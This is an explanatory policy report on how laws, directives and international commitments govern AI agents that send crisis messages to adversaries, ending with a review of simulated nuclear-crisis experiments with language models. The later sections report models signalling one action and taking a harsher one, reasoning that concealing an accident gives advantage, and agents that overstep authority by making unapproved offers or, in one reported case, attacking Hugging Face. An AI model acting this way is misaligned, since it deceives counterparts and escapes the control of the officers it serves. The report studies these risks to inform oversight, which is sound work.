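In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress addressed human control of nuclear weapons in general terms, declaring it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Congress had in mind orders to American forces, so an AI agent that passed a nuclear threat to Moscow would not violate this policy.

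### Bills in Congress in 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans, and from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. An AI agent could threaten a nuclear strike without breaking any of these limits, because the nuclear ban covers only launches.

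In June, Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force that involves AI-enabled weapons. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* adds that the bill exempts cyber capabilities, mines and certain defensive systems. Its protection for personnel who report AI misuse or safety concerns would extend beyond weapons, so a sailor who noticed an AI agent making promises to a foreign ship could probably rely on it.

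Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act comes closest to the kind of approval rule that messages to adversaries would need. It would require the defense secretary to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". Each of these uses would then need realistic operational testing and written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) lists the uses as nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the cyber category more precisely as "cyber operations with external effects".

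An ordinary radio call or email to a rival headquarters is not a cyber operation, but armed forces sometimes use their cyber units to deliver messages. In 2018 the New York Times reported that US Cyber Command was telling individual Russian operatives that it had identified them, in the hope of deterring them from interfering in that year's elections. If an AI agent broke into an adversary's network to leave such a warning, the bill would probably apply because of the break-in, whatever the warning said. The under secretary would also be approving the use in general rather than each message, much like a standing authorisation.

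The bill would not restrict non-lethal and defensive systems, according to Responsible Statecraft, and most crisis communication is both non-lethal and defensive. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that no other lawmaker had signed on to the bill when Gillibrand announced it, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

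One definition does mention communication, but with the weapon's own operator rather than the enemy. Under S. 4697, another bill before the U.S. Congress, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can pick out or attack targets with no further "intervention by or communication with a human operator".

### The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year to set Pentagon policy and spending limits. As of early December 2026, it had not enacted one for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version stalled after a vote to begin debate failed the same month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two bills. If Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and the Democrats, who won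 both chambers in November, will start again.

Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that might include the act. Thune had not yet released the text. The publicly reported disputes over the bill concern funding for the war with Iran, a proposed command for autonomous systems and limits on contractors' share buybacks.

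The Senate committee's version includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial portions from another that Senator Mark Kelly developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to test systems against adversaries who adapt, and keep records of how the systems select targets.

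These are sensible requirements for an agent that talks to an adversary, but the text ties responsibility to the use of force. The same phrase appears in S. 4682, a bill before the U.S. Congress that covers "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates. The bill would cover a language model that drafts a naval staff's messages, but it would require only that people stay responsible for the use of force, and an offer to withdraw two ships involves no force. A threat to fire is a harder case because it may be the last step before shooting.

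The Senate text also provides for a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An agent's unauthorised offer would belong in it unless the final act confines the repository to weapons. The text would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban does not cover nuclear threats, for the same reason that Slotkin's bill does not.

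If Kelly's provision survives, it would effectively override the revised directive that Trump ordered, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). There is some reason to expect AI limits to survive, since Slotkin told NOTUS that those in the bill's base text were a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). But Kelly voted against the bill in committee over its cost and the Iran war, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has approved.

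### Duties that apply to any military AI system

Some duties apply whatever an AI system does, and they can cover messages that the weapons rules miss. The best known is command responsibility, a criminal law doctrine that makes commanders liable for war crimes they should have prevented or punished. Its use here is limited because an unauthorised truce offer is not a war crime and an AI agent is not a subordinate who can be punished. American military law on dereliction of duty is more useful. A court martial could convict an officer who carelessly left an agent connected to a foreign headquarters, if monitoring the agent was part of the officer's job.

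US federal records law requires agencies to document their decisions and transactions, so the navy would have to keep the text of a message to an adversary whether a person or a program wrote it. That text alone would not show which model produced it, what instructions the model had, or how long the approving officer looked at it.

The Pentagon has been more specific about software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, record which models they used, and have a person review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If a contractor used AI to rewrite the patrol vessel's steering software, a person would have to approve the change, but no published instruction requires a person to review and approve the messages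 the vessel sends to a foreign warship.

Testing rules are also becoming broader. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The framework should cover a language model that drafts messages. But a general accuracy test would not show whether the model offers concessions when an adversary presses it, which would need a separate test.

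The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI would also cover an agent of this kind. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported on how well ten AI projects followed the tenets. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with them, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that a memo is "not a department instruction". The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the results suggest that a general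 principle would not reliably lead a project team to ask who approves an agent's messages.

Foreign ministries mostly follow government-wide rules on AI. In the United States, the White House budget office's memo M-25-21 of April 2025 requires human oversight and testing for "high-impact" uses by civilian agencies. It exempts national security systems, which probably include the State Department's secure channels. Britain's AI Playbook, published in February 2025 for all departments, calls for meaningful human control "at the right stages" and lets each department decide which stages. The Foreign Office's older practices may matter more for messages to an adversary. A British ambassador normally delivers a formal protest on instructions from London, whether a person or an AI system wrote the first draft.

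### Britain, NATO and China

British defence policy is broader than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022, including human responsibility, and issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, not just weapons, and requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for it. British staff would therefore have to assess the risks before connecting an AI agent to a rival's headquarters, but the policy does not specify who may approve an offer or a threat. Britain is more definite about nuclear weapons, which it has promised to keep under human political control whatever AI it uses in the systems around them.

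NATO's six principles of responsible use, from its 2021 AI strategy, also apply to AI in general. They require clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Switching an agent off does not recall the messages it has sent, which is also a limit of NSPM-11's idea of control. NATO's ordinary procedure is a stronger safeguard, because its 32 members take political decisions by consensus. An agent could hardly offer Russia terms on the alliance's behalf unless every member had agreed to them. The members could more easily overlook a local commander's use of an agent to arrange safe distances between aircraft.

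China has published positions on military AI but, so far as is publicly known, no detailed directive for the PLA. In a December 2021 paper, it called on governments to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people could halt them at any time. A 2022 Chinese working paper defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, run without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Very few weapons would meet all five conditions, and an AI agent that sends messages does not, because it is not lethal. The PLA's habits of command probably restrict such an agent more than these papers do, because if an officer hesitates to answer a telephone without instructions, he is unlikely to let software answer it for him.

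China, the United States and others have also made commitments to each other and at the United Nations, mostly on nuclear weapons and the use of force.

### Limits set by suppliers

The company that supplies a model can also restrict how an armed force uses it, as the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic objected to its technology being used for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. The government moved to end some of Anthropic's contracts, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. According to MeriTalk, by June a California judge had temporarily stopped the Pentagon from applying the designation, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to pause it.

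In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The clause is somewhat narrower, since it applies to companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, and it allows waivers of up to a year.

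Neither of Anthropic's objections concerned messages to adversaries. OpenAI's general usage policies of October 2025 came closer, because they forbade customers to automate high-stakes national security decisions without human review, and offering a truce would seem to be such a decision. But a government contract can set different terms, and a navy that disliked one supplier's limits could buy from another or run an open model on its own computers.

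### Whether messages need a rule of their own

None of the sponsors of the 2026 bills seems to have proposed a rule on messages to an adversary, and there has been little public debate about one. Anyone arguing for or against such a rule therefore has to draw on the debate over weapons and on existing rules on negotiation.

Existing command authority already provides much of the necessary control. An officer who let an AI agent offer binding terms without authority to negotiate would break the Pentagon's current rules. A new rule would also have to define an AI-written message. Staff officers increasingly use AI to translate, correct and summarise, so a broad definition would soon cover almost everything they send, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid. A poorly drawn definition might delay the safety calls that prevent collisions. A commander can change an order in an afternoon, whereas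 the Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09.

But the Pentagon could have made the same case against that directive in 2012, when commanders were already responsible for the weapons they used and the law of war already limited how they could use them. The Pentagon still wrote special rules for autonomy, with good reason, because engineers and procurement officials settle much of a weapon's behaviour long before a commander receives it. Similarly, whoever connects an AI agent to a channel and chooses its tools decides whether it can make an offer, and that person may be a contractor who has never heard of the rules on negotiation.

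Existing rules also cover only some of the messages an officer might send to an adversary. The negotiation rules deal with binding agreements and unilateral commitments, and the influence rules deal with planned programmes of persuasion. A message such as "The manoeuvre was unintended" falls under neither. A threat may not be covered either, unless it counts as a warning under the rules of engagement. In these cases, what officers may say depends largely on their training, their rank and their sense of what their commander would tolerate, and it would be unwise to assume that a language model has learned this. The existing rules also do not specify what an officer must check when software has written the message, or who may disconnect the agent.

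A short rule therefore seems worth having, at least for connecting an AI system to a channel with a foreign military. It could require written approval from someone who already has authority over the kinds of message the system could send. A Pentagon directive would probably work better than a statute, since the department could revise it as it learned how agents behave. The main weakness of the case for a rule is the lack of reported incidents, which means a rule written now may guard against the wrong mistake.

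## International commitments on human control and AI incidents

A Pentagon rule would restrain only American forces. A navy that receives a message from a rival's AI agent cannot tell from the text whether a person approved it, and it has no say over the rival's internal rules. Governments could address this by agreement, but since 2023 they have accepted mostly short statements about human control, with little detail and almost no legal force.

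### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes this line from the American government's summary of the meeting. The Chinese government's summary included the same point. Neither leader signed anything, so the commitment is political, and either country could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

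The statement covers very little of what an AI agent might say. An agent that threatened a nuclear strike, or offered terms for ending a nuclear war, would not be deciding to use a nuclear weapon. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France, but not China, had made a wider promise in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing" or carrying out a decision on nuclear use, and the Biden administration reused that wording in its 2024 framework. Both arguably require a person to take part in any exchange with the enemy that informs a leader's decision.

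Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the Lima statement an important point of agreement, even though the United States and China seemed to be building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

### What the two governments announced in September 2026

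Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed that the two governments use the dialogue to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

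By the end of the visit on 25 September, the governments had set up the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", in the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. China's version has "AI incidents" instead, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Asked about the term, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using its own.

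The difference matters only if the two sides mean different things. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. A program that answers a patrol vessel's radio does not meet that definition, so an official who did not want to report its mistakes could argue that the American text does not cover it.

The promise of human control comes from the Chinese readout, which Lonergan quotes as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control". The American passages she quotes deal with the dialogue and the channel. According to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*, Xi had told Trump much the same at their meeting, and said the two militaries should strengthen their mechanisms for crisis communication. Taken literally, the Chinese statement covers every AI system in either country, including one that talks to a foreign navy.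 But it gives no test of control, so a government could claim to comply because it can switch the system off.

Lonergan prefers to judge the September texts as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. As she points out, they are not arms control, because they have no provisions for enforcement or verification. The International Court of Justice once found that the minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement, but both ministers had signed those minutes, whereas in September each government published its own summary in its own vocabulary.

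### The November 2026 understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people must always have a part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The three phrases, all quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, differ considerably in scope.

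VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" without describing them, and that the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

Beijing does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's version. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives a fuller version of the Chinese readout, in which Xi also calls for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks. In both accounts Xi is making a proposal, and neither mentions military decisions. Bessent's version is plausible because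 China has argued for human control of weapons since at least 2021, but for now it rests on an American official's paraphrase.

The two presidents could have bound their countries through a spoken agreement, since such agreements can be binding and neither president needs full powers to make one. A court would first have to establish what they said and whether they meant it as a legal obligation, and a finance minister's televised summary is poor evidence of either. It is safer to treat the November agreement as a political understanding whose exact terms are unknown. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations are "major".

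Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions humans must make. He also complained that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

### The patrol vessel under the November wording

The collision in the invented case is one such scenario. In the version discussed earlier, fighting has broken out and the AI agent offers a 48-hour truce that nobody approved.

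An offer to stop fighting is a military decision in the ordinary sense, since the other side's acceptance would determine whether a commander's ships keep firing. If people must be involved in "any military decisions", the agent has broken the understanding. Under the narrowest of Bessent's phrases, the agent has not broken it, because nobody would describe a truce offer as launching an operation. "Major military actions" might include a truce across a whole strait, but probably not an hour's pause to pick up survivors.

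A reassurance is harder to classify. "We will not board your vessel" is hardly an action, let alone a major one. Whether it is a decision depends on what happened before the agent sent it, which the foreign captain could not tell from the wording. If the admiral had already ruled out boarding, the agent only reported his decision. If nobody had considered the question, the agent in effect decided it, because boarding the vessel an hour later would now break the navy's assurance.

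A threat to open fire is like a reassurance in this respect, though most officers would readily call the threat a military decision. The statement "The manoeuvre was unintended" contains no decision about future operations, so none of the three phrases covers it, even though it could affect the crisis more than any other sentence the agent might send.

The word "involved" is the most open to interpretation. On a broad reading, an officer who wrote the agent's limits a month before the collision was involved in everything it later said, and an engineer who tested it might claim the same. A standing authorisation would then satisfy the understanding, even if it covered truce offers. The wording also does not specify who must be involved, so a lieutenant could approve a truce that only an admiral or a minister has the authority to offer.

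### How the AI incident channel might work

Neither government has published a procedure for the channel. Bessent said on 10 November that it was meant to let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

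Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September which incidents would be serious enough to report or what notices each side would give. Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices than Chan's.

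An AI agent's unauthorised truce offer would meet neither threshold, because the agent has not broken into anything and nobody is hurt until one side acts on the offer. The recipient would already know about the message, but not that no officer had approved it. The sending government could use the channel to say so. If the two governments want to use the channel for retractions of this kind, they will have to list them as a permitted reason.

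A government can share information about incidents at AI companies only if it learns of them. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. Existing rules are patchy. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but the state does not conduct relations with China. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a computer, but not one that only misled someone.

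Companies can also be slow to discover what their own AI agents have done. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the US government might have had nothing useful to tell China for a week. A navy should learn of its own agent's mistakes faster, as long as someone is reading the messages the agent sends.

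It is also unsettled who would send a notice and who would answer it. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff could explain that an agent had malfunctioned, but they could hardly tell a foreign navy that a truce was void, because that is a statement about what the admiral and his government intend. Someone who could have authorised the original offer would need to approve that kind of notice.

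Lawyers may also delay the sender, because reporting an incident means admitting that the system belonged to the sender's state. That admission could help the other side show that the system's conduct was an act of that state. Governments also worry about revealing how their systems work, and Triolo thought that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

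A notice about an AI accident is useful only if the receiving side believes it. In a CNBC interview, according to Frudd, Bessent blamed AI attacks on "the Chinese models", although the agents that attacked Hugging Face were built on American models. An official who holds Bessent's view might not believe a Chinese notice about an accident.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modelling the dialogue on the long-running maritime safety talks between the US and Chinese navies. They think such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, since China suspended them in 2022 over Taiwan. A narrow scope might also leave out armed forces; a paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers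 misuse of AI by non-state actors the most promising place to begin.

### Proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Shortly before the September summit, two participants, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published recommendations, which The Straits Times summarised.

Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or on strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system may malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and that the victim may be unable to tell an accident from an attack that was ordered. The same reasoning applies to messages, because a navy that receives an unexpected offer is no better able to tell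 whether anyone authorised it.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines: AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare should also be protected. He also wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate before a person can step in. For example, one country's defensive system might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. An admiral whose agent had just offered a truce would need to send a similar message, and a military hotline would suit this better than the September channel if civilian technicians end up running that channel.

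Jiang's most useful idea for crisis messages is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warns, the United States and China could use the same words to justify quite different degrees of autonomy. One navy might consider its agent under human control because an officer approves every message, and another because an officer approved a list of permitted subjects months earlier. If neither knows the other's practice, an American captain could mistake a Chinese agent's routine output for an offer that an officer had considered, or dismiss such an offer as routine output.

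States would find it difficult to agree on a definition of human control. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed "meaningful human control" over weapons for more than ten years without settling what it means, and the Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. A definition written for weapons might also not fit messages, because a person who chooses only the subject of a message leaves its wording to the machine, whereas selecting a target is the main decision in an attack. Neither side could inspect the other's headquarters to check whether anyone actually reads the drafts.

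Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions whether another hotline would help, given that Chinese officials did not take American calls about the balloon in 2023. She shares the view that Chinese officials stay silent until the leadership has settled its response, which "may take days if not longer". That delay is a serious problem for a hotline meant to move faster than automated exchanges, but less so for one used for retractions. A government that wants to disown its AI agent's message only needs the other side to read the notice, which a written line can deliver even if nobody will reply.

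Timing is also in dispute. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between government technical experts and postponing red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Neither government has publicly endorsed what Sisson and Jiang propose. The Straits Times notes that the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI in Beijing, while several agencies share the subject in Washington, so an American negotiator would have to consult more officials.

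The unofficial talks have continued. At a 13th round, Chinese and U.S. experts compared what they meant by "loss of control" and ran an exercise on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. Comparing meanings is slow work, but a shared definition would probably have to start with it.

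### United Nations resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, in December 2024. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. It is broad enough to cover an AI agent on a naval staff. A follow-up resolution a year later arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, The Straits Times reports.

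In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a separate resolution, led by Mexico, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls on nuclear-armed states to declare that people will keep control of these systems and that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already accepted most of this in 2022 and again in Lima, so it presumably objected more to the General Assembly telling nuclear powers what to declare than to human control itself.

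General Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations. Neither text deals with messages between adversaries. The "communications" in the nuclear resolution are the networks that carry warnings and orders within one country's forces.

### The Political Declaration and the summits on military AI

The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more detailed. The State Department launched it in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is expressly non-binding. The February draft repeated the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons, but the November text left it out.

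Of these texts, the declaration best fits an AI agent that sends crisis messages, because it applies to military AI in general. It calls for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command, and for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications", which could reasonably include bargaining with an enemy. It also calls for states to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and to train the people who approve the use of AI to resist automation bias. It does not specify who may approve an offer to an enemy.

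The Hague meeting began a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which restored the promise of human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it. Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, which included commitments on human responsibility and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China declined.

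The summit documents encourage governments to share information about their policies and build confidence in each other. Neither they nor the Political Declaration sets a rule for what an AI system may say to an adversary. Of these commitments, only the US–China incident channel creates a means of communication between rivals. It is meant for people to exchange notices about AI, and nothing published so far settles whether an AI system could write or send these notices.

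## How AI models behave in simulated crises and negotiations

No agreement between governments limits what an AI system may say to an adversary, so each government has to judge for itself how far to trust such a system. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers let language models run simulated countries. Most researchers wanted to know whether the models would start wars and paid less attention to the messages the models sent.

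An AI agent that speaks for an armed force could fail in three ways. It could escalate, for example by adding a threat its commander did not want. It could misread the other side and mistake a serious warning for a bluff. It could promise more than its instructions allow. Nearly all the crisis experiments measured escalation, and the most detailed one from 2026 also measured misreading. No published crisis experiment appears to have counted unauthorised promises, so the evidence on them comes mainly from buying, selling and customer service.

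### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed recent experiment is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

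On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then signalled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic and conventional moves to full-scale nuclear war. Both models moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn.

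At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave 95% as the share of games with nuclear use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the figure in its headline for nuclear threats and posturing. Both are right, because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of the games.

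Eight of the 30 actions conceded something to the opponent, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But real crises often involve deadlines, such as an ultimatum or a truce that is about to expire, and a navy that tested a model only in open-ended talks could badly misjudge how it would behave under a deadline.

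Escalation also depended on the opposing model, and a government cannot choose which model its adversary uses. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, they reached threats of strategic strikes, and the game ended after 16 turns.

### What the models signalled and what they did

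The part of Payne's study most relevant to crisis messages compares what the models signalled with what they did. Overall, the models did what they had signalled about 70% of the time, but Gemini did so only about half the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, with 84% of its low-level actions matching its signals. In the middle of the escalation scale, which includes the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. On the last turn of one long game, it signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

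Payne calls this deception and stresses that nobody instructed the models to deceive. He told Axios that the models "could, and did, say one thing and do another". The private reasoning he quotes gives his claim some support, since Gemini wrote that it could separate its public fervour from its private calculations.

One of his main examples is weaker. He describes GPT-5.2 building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then striking on the 19th. But on that turn it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose the action it had signalled. A rule that simulated accidents then turned the campaign into full-scale nuclear war. The opponent was surprised partly because the game displayed the signal too late.

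In Payne's game, one model both wrote the messages and controlled the forces. A naval staff would more likely let an AI agent write messages while officers commanded the ships. Such an agent could not break its own promises, but it could still announce actions the officers did not plan to take. It might also understate what the officers intended to do, as Claude did in the game, and so make a warning less effective.

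Threats seldom worked in the simulation. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of actual tactical nuclear uses. Since the opponents were also language models, this is weak evidence of how a human government would respond.

AI agents can also use messages to set informal rules for each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines how agents in strategic games signal their intentions and create these rules, and analyses their private reasoning. Such a rule might calm a crisis, but a friendly message could also lead one navy to relax while the other prepared to strike.

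### Misreading and accidents

Payne measured misreading by comparing each model's predictions with what its opponent then did. Each action had a hidden value, up to 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed.

These averages don't show the errors that decided games. Claude was far ahead on the 11th turn of a 12-turn game. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat and might be losing its resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. An AI agent advising an admiral with the same reasoning would have told him that the adversary might be about to give way.

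The accident rule created situations similar to the collision in the invented case. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The model whose action changed had information about the accident, but its opponent had only the result. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

After a real accident, a navy would normally want to tell the other side quickly that the manoeuvre was unintended. Some of the models treated keeping quiet as an advantage. Claude reasoned that its opponent did not know about the accident and might assume that it and a deliberate nuclear move were part of the same plan. GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident might usefully convince its opponent that it was unpredictable. If an agent that reasoned this way drafted the first message after a collision, it might omit that the collision was an accident, which the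 other captain would most need to know.

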